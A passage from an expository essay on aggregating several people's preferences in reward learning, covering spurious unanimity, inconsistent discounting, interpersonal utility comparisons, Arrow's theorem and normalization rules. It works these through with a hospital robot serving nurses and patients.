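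0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10.

Both prefer to fight, and a society that respects unanimous preferences would have to prefer the duel too. But they can't both be right about their chances. If one of them wins with probability p, his expected utility is 6p − 5 and his opponent's is 1 − 6p. These add up to −4 whatever p is.

The gentlemen want opposite results and expect opposite results, so they prefer the same option. Mongin (2015) calls such cases spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He argues that society has no reason to act on a shared preference when people hold it for conflicting reasons.

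The problem extends well beyond duels. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) allowed individuals to hold different beliefs and looked for rules under which society has its own probability and utility functions, maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences. Under some technical conditions, the only such rules are dictatorial, meaning that society adopts one person's preferences. Under the strong Pareto condition, no such rule exists except, according to Mongin's later summary, when the individuals have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

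Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's solution is to apply Pareto indifference only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that society's beliefs are a weighted combination of individual beliefs. If the duellists' beliefs get equal weight, society gives each man a 50% chance. The duel is then worth −2 to each of them, and society no longer has to approve of it. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) suggest counting a unanimous preference only if one set of beliefs could justify it for everybody. The duel fails this test because each man would need at least a five-in-six chance of winning, and they can't both have that.

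Agreement about probabilities can be misleading too. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the restricted condition can require society to adopt a preference that everyone would drop if they shared their private information. Suppose the robot will crash at a corner only if the floor is wet and a bed is in the way. The nurse knows the floor is wet and thinks there is a 10% chance of a bed. The patient can see the bed and thinks there is a 10% chance of a wet floor. They agree that the risk of a crash is 10% and both accept it, although together they know enough to be certain the robot will crash.

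In a hybrid reward learner's data, demonstrations depend more on people's beliefs than preference answers do. Demonstrators act before they know the result, while people who answer after watching a recording judge a finished run and have much less to predict. Suppose that nurses and patients alike assign a utility of 1 to a fast run without a bump, 0 to a slow run and −9 to a run that bumps into someone. A nurse drives fast because she believes that 5% of fast runs end in a bump, which gives an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The true rate is 20%, so the expected utility of driving fast is actually 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.

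If a learner is given the true rate and assumes that the nurse also knows it and chooses well, it will infer that a bump is no worse than −4 for her. The patients' answers suggest −9. The nurse and the patients seem to disagree about how bad a bump is, although they agree completely, and a merged reward will probably penalize bumps less than any of them would. Pitis notes that one can justify Harsanyi's assumption by applying one set of probabilities, such as the robot's own, to everyone's utilities. This would work here if the hospital knew the nurse's utilities. But her steering could equally mean that she thinks bumps are rare or that she doesn't mind them much, so the hospital would have to ask her what she expected to happen.

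The hospital can also create the problem by asking preference questions about settings instead of results. Suppose it asks everyone whether the robot should choose its own pace. The nurses may say yes because they expect it to hurry, and the patients because they expect it to go slowly. Both groups would then approve of the setting because they have opposite expectations about the result, as the two gentlemen did about the duel.

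### Patients who leave on Friday

Pitis extends Harsanyi's theorem to tasks that unfold over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor between 0 and 1 says how much a reward loses in value with each step of delay. Pitis's example combines two objectives, work and play. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, so future work counts for nearly as much as work today. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for much less. Adding up the two discounted totals gives:

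| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the totals are the same the next day, so the agent postpones work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. If individuals may have any discount factors, no aggregate with an ordinary Markovian reward can satisfy four conditions together: the individuals and society follow the expected-utility axioms, society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, every individual's preferences make some difference, and nobody's plans change merely because time has passed. The difficulty disappears when all the discount factors are equal.

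To stick to its plan, the agent has to remember how long ago it made the plan. After one day, work has kept 0.9 of its value and play 0.5, so play's weight relative to work falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, of its original level. If the agent applies this lower weight on the second day, always working is worth 3.00, and another day of play followed by work is worth 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.98, so the agent starts work as planned. Pitis's solution is to make the reward depend on history in this way, which takes only one extra parameter for each objective.

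Nurses and patients may well discount the future differently. A patient who goes home on Friday has little reason to care how the robot behaves next month, but the nurse will still be there. If they do discount differently, a hybrid reward learner that fits one Markovian reward function can't represent a consistent sum of their wishes, however much data it has. Adding the memory creates another problem. If the nurse's daily discount factor were 0.9 and the patient's 0.5, the patient's relative weight would fall below 0.3% after ten days, and a new patient who inherited that weight along with the bed would have almost no influence on the robot. Pitis also proposes a compromise, historical discounting, which gives up some consistency over time to be fairer between generations.

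## Why can choices alone not put two people on one scale?

Harsanyi's weighted sum needs weights, which depend on how much a gain to the nurse counts relative to a gain to the patient. A reward learner observes only their choices, and it can't infer that comparison from them, however many it records. A learner that adds people's rewards together therefore has to assume the comparison.

### A sum that changes with the units

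Suppose the robot can do either A or B. A is better than B by 1 on the nurse's utility scale and worse by 0.8 on the patient's, so A's total is higher by 0.2. If we double all the patient's utilities, he would still make the same choices, even between gambles. But A is now worse than B by 1.6 on his scale, so B's total is higher by 0.6.

The patient's scale allows this because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function u describes the same preferences as a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. This property is called affine invariance. A statement about utilities is meaningful only if it stays true under all such changes. "The patient prefers B to A" stays true, and so does "his step from A to B is twice his step from B to C", because a multiplies both steps and b cancels out. "The patient loses less than the nurse gains" can become false, because the patient's a and the nurse's a can be chosen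 independently.

Some rules depend on the zero of a person's scale and others on its unit. The table uses the rewards for the robot's three original runs as utilities and shows the patient's column rewritten in two ways.

| Run | Nurse | Patient | Patient, tripled | Patient, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Slow | 1 | 4 | 12 | 14 |

With the original numbers, the medium run has the highest sum and is best for whoever is worse off, so maximin selects it too. Tripling the patient's numbers changes the sums to 7, 12 and 13, and the slow run now has the highest. Adding 10 to the patient's original numbers instead leaves the medium run with the highest sum, but the nurse is now worse off in every run, so maximin selects the fast one. Adding utilities therefore requires a common unit, while maximin requires a way to tell who is worse off.

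### Steady choices and strong preferences

Reward learning has the same gap, in a form that is easier to miss. The Bradley–Terry probability that person i picks run A over run B is

σ(βᵢ × [Rᵢ(A) − Rᵢ(B)]),

so a person's choices reveal only the product of β and the reward difference. Take a nurse with a reward difference of 0.5 and β = 3, and a patient with a difference of 3 and β = 0.5. Both products are 1.5, and each of them picks the preferred run 82% of the time. The nurse hardly minds which run the robot makes but chooses steadily. The patient minds a great deal but is tired and often presses the wrong button. If their differences stand in the same ratio for every pair of runs, no number of further questions will tell them apart.

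Economists face this problem whenever they fit the same formula to people's purchases or votes. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) explains that a researcher who sees only the choices cannot tell whether they came from one set of coefficients or from a rescaled set with a different amount of noise. According to *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), researchers usually fix the scale of the noise and estimate everything else. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) lists other remedies, such as fixing one of the utility coefficients or using outside information about the scale of utility.

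For one person, fixing β = 1 is harmless because it only sets a unit, like choosing to measure in metres. If several people share a reward function, the analyst still has to fix only one β, and the data determine everyone else's relative to it. *Nested logit* (2026) gives a similar result for models that sort options into groups with different noise levels, where the analyst must fix exactly one scale, however many levels of grouping there are. But if each person has a separate reward function, the analyst must fix each person's β separately. The first choice of β sets a unit, and every later one equates another person's unit with the first person's, which is an interpersonal comparison. In this case, setting β = 1 for everyone on a ward with 520 people makes 519 interpersonal comparisons.

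These comparisons count whoever chooses more predictably as caring more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the logit model "also a social-choice assumption once labelers are heterogeneous". According to *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020), the units of average utility in a population also depend on the scale assumption the analyst chose, and one way of measuring that average treats everyone's preferences as equally intense.

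The assumption is especially doubtful when practised people demonstrate and casual ones answer. For example, the nurses may have steered the robot for weeks, while the patients only glance at recordings. If we knew their gains and losses on a common scale, the fast run might be worth 0.5 more than the quiet one to a nurse and 1 less to a patient. With β = 4, the nurse picks the fast run 88% of the time. With β = 0.5, the patient picks it 38% of the time. A learner that sets β = 1 for both will infer that the nurse gains 2 and the patient loses 0.5. Summed over the two people, the fast run then appears better by 1.5, although the quiet run is actually better by 0.5. Pooling equal numbers of their choices also favours the fast run, which is picked 63% of the time.

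If there is no common scale, the example has no true sum. The learner's answer is then arbitrary rather than wrong, because other values of β fit the same choices equally well and give the opposite answer. The bias can also favour the people who answer preference questions. If steering is difficult and comparing recordings is easy, as Ghosal and colleagues suggest it may be, they will appear to care more than the demonstrators.

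When researchers estimate β from a reward function they chose, they measure how consistently a person earns the points they assigned. To compare people using this estimate, we would have to assume that people pursue their own wishes as consistently as they pursue points, and that a point matters as much to a patient as to a nurse. But a patient in pain may ignore the points and still care a lot about the noise.

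Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe β as a measure of an annotator's reliability or expertise, which is natural when everyone is judging the same reward. They add that a single β for each person can be too crude, because someone may be reliable on some kinds of question and unreliable on others. For example, a nurse might judge speed well from a recording but noise badly. Her choices would then understate how much she cares about noise relative to speed, so reliability can be confused with strength of preference even within one person.

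How often someone chooses one response over another gives some evidence of how strongly they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person made each comparison many times, the Bradley–Terry model would recover that person's utilities up to an added constant. People who care more may also look more carefully. But the link between frequency and strength is loose when comparing two people, and real data sets are rarely suited to testing it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that these data sets typically contain a single comparison of any two responses, and that Bradley–Terry gives two improvements equal importance whenever people choose them equally often, even if one matters far more. In its experiments, Bradley–Terry also poorly predicted the preference strengths that labelers stated directly.

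### Robbins and Arrow

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation could test whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, so economics could not make that comparison as a science. Roberts (2006) writes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that this idea "still casts a shadow over welfare economics".

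Kenneth Arrow accepted it. He wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* records, and he looked for a way to combine people's preferences using only their rankings. He wanted an aggregation rule to meet five conditions:

1. Universal domain: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people have.
2. Ordering: the answer ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never runs in a circle.
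3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

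Each rule from the earlier sections violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting violates ordering because it produces a cycle for Zeng and colleagues' three patients. The plurality rule, which demonstrations tend to follow, violates weak Pareto because it ties two runs that nobody ranks first, even if everyone prefers one to the other. The Borda rule violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three people and four options, where a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. One person ranks the options A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first person moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The first person could also make A win by lying about where they rank B.

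Amartya Sen asked in 1970 whether better information would help, and replaced Arrow's rankings with numerical utilities. This change alone did not avoid Arrow's result. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, quotes Sen's verdict that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof. By independence, a rule that compares A with B may use only each person's utilities for those two options. Suppose the patient's are 0.1 and 0.9. His zero and unit are arbitrary, so we may multiply both numbers by 1.25 and add 49.875, which gives 50 and 51. We can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order this way. The rule can therefore use only the order of the two utilities, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

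The possibilities reopened when Sen also allowed comparisons between people.

### What each kind of comparison permits

Sen described each kind of comparison by the changes of scale that leave the information the same. The fewer changes we allow, the more information the numbers carry. The last column lists the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions.

| What we can compare | Permitted changes of scale | Rules available |
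|---|---|---|
| Ordinal only: each person's own ranking | Any increasing change, separately for each person | None |
| Each person's own utility differences | A separate zero and unit for each person | None |
| Levels: who is better off | Any increasing change, the same for everyone | Maximin, and rules that follow another fixed position, such as the best-off |
| Units: who gains more | One unit for everyone, separate zeros | Weighted sums; only the plain sum if the rule treats everyone alike |
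| Full comparability: levels and units | One unit and one zero for everyone | Both maximin and sums |

A learner that estimates each person's reward separately, without knowing anyone's β, is in the second row. It can compare the patient's differences in reward with each other, but not with the nurse's. Setting β = 1 for everyone adds no data, yet it moves the learner to the fourth row, where it may add the two people's rewards together. The learner still cannot use maximin because, as Liu and colleagues note, paired comparisons identify only differences in reward. Without a common zero, it cannot determine whether the nurse or the patient is worse off.

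*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) shows that comparing levels can also fix the units when each person's own differences are already meaningful. If two of the nurse's situations match two of the patient's in level, the step between them must be the same size for both people. We could match two unmarked thermometers in the same way, using the freezing and boiling points of water.

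Even full comparability rules out some reasonable views. In Roberts's example, a society of two considers utilities of 8 and 14 as good as 10 and 10. Doubling the distances from 10 is a permitted change of scale, so this society must also consider 6 and 18 as good as 10 and 10. Its aversion to inequality cannot increase as inequality grows. Prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more for people who have less, also requires a fixed point, such as a zero that means the same for everybody.

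We often know something about how two people's units compare without knowing the exact ratio. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, who surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Sen proposed ranking one option above another only when its total utility is higher at every ratio between people's units that we consider possible, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

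On the ward, suppose a learner with β = 1 infers that each of 20 nurses gains 2 from the fast run and each of 500 patients loses 0.5. The nurses' total gain is 40 and the patients' total loss is 250, so the quiet run wins. The nurses' gains could outweigh the patients' losses only if the patients chose more than six times as steadily as the nurses, which is unlikely because the nurses are more practised. The hospital can therefore choose the quiet run without knowing anybody's β. With only 20 patients, the total loss would be 10, and the quiet run would win only if the nurses were more than four times as steady as the patients, so the hospital would need to know much more about both groups.

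### Are comparisons necessary at all?

Baccelli explains that most specialists now reject the conclusion, reached by several theorists in the 1970s, that a rule either compares people's welfare or ends in dictatorship. They reject it because some rules don't assume comparability and give up independence instead. Two examples are the Borda rule and relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best and then adds them up. Changing a person's zero or unit beforehand doesn't affect the result of either rule. Both violate independence because a person's scores for A and B depend on which other options are available.

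Blackorby and Bossert prefer to keep independence, and conclude that a reasonable rule must use interpersonal comparisons. Their position has some appeal in the ward example, where adding a squeaky copy of the slow run changed the Borda winner. But independence also rules out information that most people would consider relevant, such as how many other runs a patient ranks between A and B.

Baccelli defends a revised version of the older view. The Borda rule still compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. Relative utilitarianism compares fractions of each person's range from worst to best, which don't depend on the zero or unit of that person's scale. According to Baccelli, giving up independence helps only because it allows comparisons like these.

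Roberts's interpretation of the Borda rule fits this view. A utilitarian who knows only everyone's rankings has no reason to expect the step between one person's first and second choices to be larger than the step between another person's second and third, so she gives every step the same size and adds them up. This is a sensible guess, but it is also a judgement about people. Two patients who rank the runs alike get the same score, even if the fast run keeps one awake all night and the other barely notices it.

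Baccelli also describes a way to keep independence without assuming that people's scales are comparable. If each person's utilities are positive and have a meaningful zero, we can multiply the utilities people assign to each option. The nurse's and patient's original utilities give products of 4, 9 and 4 for the fast, medium and slow runs. Doubling the patient's numbers doubles every product, so the medium run still wins. But adding 10 to the patient's numbers gives 44, 39 and 14, so the fast run wins. The method therefore needs a meaningful zero, which neither gambles nor paired comparisons provide.

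Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, two economists who accept the newer view, remarked in 2004 that it may not be very profound to say that every rule compares something, since even choosing a dictator does. Baccelli answers that this remark risks missing the bigger picture. A hospital has to choose a particular rule, so it matters what that rule treats as equal. The Borda rule treats one step in the nurse's ranking as equal to one step in the patient's. A fit with β = 1 assigns the same strength of preference to everyone who has an 88% chance of picking the fast run. A patient could reasonably object to either assumption, and the hospital would have to justify its choice.

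### Imagining oneself in another's place

Harsanyi thought Robbins and his followers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. He gives the example of a Mozart concert ticket he can't use. To decide which friend should have it, he would consider who would enjoy the concert most, which is an interpersonal comparison of utility differences. Voters and officials make the same kind of comparison when they ask who would benefit most from public help.

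Harsanyi describes how we do this with a function V(position, characteristics), which gives the utility of someone with certain psychological characteristics in a certain position. The position covers the person's resources and circumstances, and the characteristics cover everything about upbringing, experience and genes that makes people's tastes differ. Because the characteristics account for all these differences, V itself is the same for everyone. When a nurse imagines being a light sleeper in the bed nearest the corridor, she is estimating V for that bed and that sleeper. Her estimate may be badly wrong, especially if the patient's background is very different from hers, but Harsanyi argues that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful.

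This is a strong reply to the claim that such comparisons mean nothing, but it doesn't help a learner that has only choices. The patient always chooses as himself, so his choices compare different positions with his characteristics held fixed. We could double V for everyone who shares his characteristics without changing anyone's choices. Evidence for one V over another has to come from elsewhere, such as what a lost night's sleep does to people, or a nurse's memory of her own stay in hospital. Harsanyi and Robbins disagree about whether such evidence is good enough.

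Harsanyi accepted that if a group of people claim to get great pleasure from an esoteric form of abstract art that leaves him cold, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought such cases were rare in moral and political decisions, and that we can judge ordinary pleasures and misfortunes much better. A late delivery and a night of broken sleep are both fairly ordinary misfortunes.

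## What common scales have been proposed?

Harsanyi compared people by imagining himself in their place, but a program that adds up the rewards of 520 people needs an explicit rule. Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed several. Each rule treats one quantity as equally large for everyone, such as the difference in reward between a person's worst and best options or the value of a dollar, and measures every other gain and loss against it.

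### The same range for everyone

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that adding up people's utilities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. Their main change is to let the group's ranking of two options depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other. They argue that we can only learn this strength by comparing the two options with others, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

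Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example from Pearce to show that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on which other outcomes are considered. In outcome x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. In outcome y, the fifth child is cured and the others get 1,000 toys each. Four of the five children prefer x. But suppose we also consider outcomes in which one of the other four dies. On a scale from that child's own death (0) to the best outcome (1), one extra toy is worth almost nothing, so y ranks far above x.

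Aziz (2019) collects other arguments for the rule in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. Rescaling resembles giving each person one vote, and nobody can gain influence by multiplying all their numbers by ten, though a patient could still exaggerate by reporting a tolerable run as a 0. Aziz also gives an argument that doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If a run achieves 90% of the highest possible total on the rescaled utilities, no alternative could raise everybody's utility by more than a ninth, whatever unit we use for each person. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives the same sum from axioms about how a fair bargain should treat risk.

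The next table applies the rule to one nurse, who cares about speed, and one patient, who cares only about rattling. Their utilities already run from 0 to 1.

| Run | Nurse | Patient | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast, rattling | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| B: slow, silent | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| C: slower, silent | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| D: slower, rattling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

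Equal range picks run B, by a margin of 0.05. The last column comes from a different rule, which picks run A.

### The same spread for everyone

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose giving everyone's utilities the same variance. They write mainly about how a person who is unsure which moral theory is right can put the theories' numbers on one scale, but they also intend the method for comparing people.

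They object that equal range depends only on a theory's two extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Under equal range, a lie is as bad by the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are by the first, so she must not lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%. Almost every choice spans the whole range of a theory that sorts everything into two classes, while ordinary choices span very little of the range of a theory with a few extreme outcomes.

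The patient in the table also sorts the runs into two classes, while the nurse has one favourite and hardly distinguishes the other three. The standard deviation of the utilities (the square root of their variance) is 0.5 for the patient and about 0.426 for the nurse. If we divide each person's utilities by their own standard deviation and add the results, run A totals 1/0.426 = 2.35 and run B totals 0.05/0.426 + 1/0.5 = 2.12.

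Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend this on the principle of "equal say", meaning equal influence over the decision, and make the principle precise in two ways. The first is geometric and treats a person's utilities for the four runs as the coordinates of a point. Someone who is indifferent between all the runs lies on the line where every coordinate is equal, and has no influence on a sum. The further a person is from that line, the more influence they have, and the distance is proportional to the standard deviation. On the original scales, the nurse is 0.85 from the line and the patient is 1.00 from it, so equal range gives the patient more say. This argument depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, it supports equal range.

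The second argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose we give someone slightly more weight in a sum without knowing what the other people want. The chance that this reverses the ranking of two runs is proportional to the difference between that person's utilities for them, and so is the person's benefit from a reversal. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the squared difference, which averages twice the variance for two randomly drawn runs. Equal variance gives everyone the same expected benefit from a little extra weight. If we count only the chance of a reversal, we should equalise the average absolute difference instead.

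These are good arguments about influence, and they are arguably better for people than for moral theories because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge, one can be unfair to a person but perhaps not to a theory. They are weaker as arguments about welfare. Like the Borda rule, equal variance and equal range can give identical numbers to two patients who suffer very differently from the noise, as long as both take the same gambles. A hospital could defend either scale as a way of sharing power, but it could not cite the totals as evidence that run A does more good.

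### Which runs count

Both rules depend on which options are listed. If we remove run D, which nobody would choose, the choice under equal range is still run B. But under equal variance the choice changes from run A to run B, because A's total is now 2.17 and B's is 2.23.

Equal range has the same weakness when the new option is extreme. Suppose there is also a run E, which is as slow as D and sounds a siren, and its utility is −1 for the patient and 0 for the nurse. The patient's range has doubled, so rescaling halves the differences between his utilities for the other runs. Run A's total is now 1.50 and run B's is still 1.05, so adding a run that nobody wants decides the choice in the nurse's favour. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called equal range "extremely unsatisfactory" for this kind of reason.

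Gonczarowski and Segev derive a version that avoids the problem. They measure each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and lotteries over options where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Runs C, D and E drop out because, for each of them, another run is at least as good for both people and better for one. That leaves A, B and lotteries between them. The nurse then gains exactly one unit from A over B and the patient loses exactly one, so the two runs tie. With twenty such nurses and five hundred such patients, B would win by 480 units. When only two runs remain, this method is a majority vote and again ignores strength of preference.

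One could instead fix the list in advance. Peitler and Schlag give axioms for two versions of equal range, one that rescales over the options currently available and another over everything possible in the setting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version of their own rule, which averages the variance over all decisions that might come up, weighted by how likely each is. The narrow version makes every decision equally important to everyone, so a choice between two nearly silent runs would matter as much to the patient as a choice between silence and a siren.

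The narrow version can also rank runs in a cycle. When only two runs are available, any narrow rule scores each person's preferred run 1 and the other 0, which amounts to a majority vote, so it reproduces the majority cycle of Zeng and colleagues' three patients. The broad version avoids this, but the hospital would have to know roughly how every run the robot might make compares with every other.

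This problem especially affects hybrid reward learners, because demonstrators and answerers rarely face the same options. A nurse can steer the robot at any pace from a crawl to full speed. A patient may see only recordings of moderately quiet runs, whose utilities for him lie between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale that covers everything the robot can do. A program that stretches the utilities of each group's own options to run from 0 to 1 multiplies the differences between the patient's utilities by five. Patients therefore gain influence when the engineers show them runs that are closer together, whereas in the pooled fit they gained it when the runs were further apart.

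### Asking what people would pay

Money seems to offer a scale that doesn't depend on the list. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum propose training language models on willingness to pay. A labeller sees two responses and states the most they would spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. The program then looks for a reward function r that minimises

Σ [r(better) − r(worse) − payment]²,

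so that differences in reward match the payments as closely as possible.

They motivate this with an impossibility theorem about a single person. Suppose one robot is better at corners and another is better in lifts. A nurse's answers reveal which robot she prefers in each place, but not whether she cares more about corners or lifts. Her overall choice of robot depends on that, so no method that sees only such answers can always pick the one she prefers. If she would pay $5 for the better cornering and $1 for the better performance in lifts, she prefers the first robot. A second theorem shows that if the data include how much a person would pay for one response over another, for every pair of responses to every prompt, maximising the fitted reward always selects the available model that the person prefers. The proof assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to that person as the last.

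Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labellers, who reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than choosing. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also judge the models as whole systems. Training on payments favoured the model labellers preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the rates were 91.7% and 33.3%. In a more realistic training run, using payments hardly changed how often the model favoured the better response (51.6% against 51.1%). Weighting each case by the stated payment widened the gap (56.7% against 52.8%), so the improvement was mostly on the cases that mattered more to labellers.

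This is good evidence that people can report how much they care, but not yet that we can add up their reports. Whitfill and Slocum say explicitly that they want to learn one preference, the developer's, and are not aggregating across people. On the ward, the obvious difficulty is that a dollar means less to richer patients. A well-off patient might pay $50 for a silent night, while a poorer patient who needs it more could pay only $10. Adding their payments would give the first patient five times the weight.

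Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which cancels out the dollar units and would remove this difference. They justify the step with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a constant doesn't change the preference it represents. That is true of one person's reward function, but dividing different people's payments by different constants changes their relative weights. If all the labellers are estimating what the developer wants, the step corrects for their different ideas of a reasonable price. If they are expressing their own wishes, the step again gives each labeller equal variance, over whichever pairs of responses they happened to see.

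Even among people with similar incomes, the result depends on the choice of money as the scale. In an example adapted from Peitler and Schlag, the nurse would pay $3 for the fast run and the patient would pay $2 for the slow one, so the fast run wins. But the nurse is busy and values ten minutes at $3, while the patient has little to do and values ten minutes at 50 cents. She would therefore give up ten minutes for the fast run and he would give up forty for the slow one, so the slow run wins if the scale is time.

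Equal range and money can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy. Peitler and Schlag describe a firm that may charge students $20 and adults $35, or has to charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. With separate prices it is $10,000 for students and $61,250 for adults, and with a single price it is $2,500 and $80,000, so the single price gives the higher total. But if we measure each group's surplus as a fraction of what it would get at a price of zero, the single price lowers the students' fraction from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, equal range favours separate prices.

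### A measuring unit that everybody values

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when we may treat several people's utilities as having the same unit at all. Their starting example has two goods, and each person s has a utility of the form

uˢ(x₁, x₂) = vˢ(x₂) + x₁.

People may value the second good differently, but giving anyone t more units of the first good always raises their utility by exactly t. Economists call such a utility function quasilinear and the first good the numeraire. For everyone, a utility difference of 3 therefore equals the value of three more units of the numeraire.

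Caradonna and Raines extend this to settings with no suitable physical good. They replace the good with a family of changes φₜ, where φₜ(x) is the situation x with t units of something added. Adding t units and then t′ more has to be the same as adding t + t′. A set of utilities is comparable, by their definition, if one such family satisfies

uˢ(φₜ(x)) = uˢ(x) + t

for every person s and every situation x. The changes don't refer to anyone's preferences, so they can serve as an outside measuring stick. They then prove that a planner who uses only comparisons in this unit, and who respects independence, strong Pareto and equal treatment of individuals, must rank outcomes by the sum of the utilities. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that people's units were comparable, whereas this one gives a condition that we can check.

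Everyone has to want more of the common unit, so no unit exists if no change would please everybody. For example, if θ is +1 for every nurse and −1 for every patient, any change that pleases the nurses displeases the patients, so their utilities have no common unit in this sense.

The robot's original reward function, w × speed + (1 − w) × quiet, gives a better case, because everybody likes both features. Let the nurse's w be 0.8 and the patient's 0.2. One possible unit is an extra point of speed together with an extra point of quiet, which raises both rewards by 1. But an extra point of quiet alone is also a valid unit. It raises the nurse's reward by 0.2 and the patient's by 0.8, so we divide their rewards by 0.2 and 0.8. An extra point of speed works in the same way with the two numbers swapped. The totals for the three original runs are:

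| Run | Unit: speed and quiet together | Unit: quiet | Unit: speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 21.25 | 10 |
| Medium | 6 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Slow | 5 | 10 | 21.25 |

Each unit satisfies the definition, but each leads to a different choice of run. When we measure in quiet, the nurse's numbers are large because she cares little about quiet and would need a lot of it to make up for a loss of speed. When we measure in dollars, the rich patient's numbers are large for the same reason. Caradonna and Raines accept that several units may be valid and that choosing between them requires further economic or moral reasons. They also don't claim that comparable utilities measure how happy anyone is.

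Caradonna and Raines's theory shows how some familiar rules are related. For gambles over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prize, the rule depends on the unit used to compare utilities. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability in some direction that everyone likes, the rule is Harsanyi's weighted sum, and the choice of direction fixes the weights. If that shift goes from the worst prize to the best, the result is relative utilitarianism. If the unit multiplies the chances of every prize except the worst by the same factor, the comparable utilities are logarithms of the original utilities, measured from the worst prize. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original utilities, which gives the Nash product. Caradonna and Raines prove that in a sufficiently varied population the only other possibilities are mixtures of these. So supporters of Harsanyi's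 sum and of the Nash product can agree that society should add up comparable utilities, and disagree only about the unit. The derivation of relative utilitarianism doesn't carry over directly to the ward, because the nurse's best run may be the patient's worst.

They also warn about adding up money values. In their example, three households face two tax reforms that raise the same revenue, and each household's utility is expressed in money at the same reference prices. These money values have no common unit. Adding them up favours one reform, while adding comparable utilities for the same households favours the other.

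### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

A different approach starts from ratings. Some people give scores between 40 and 60 out of 100 and others use the whole scale, so a score of 70 may mean different things. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting two numbers for each rater j:

score = αⱼ × r(response) + βⱼ + noise.

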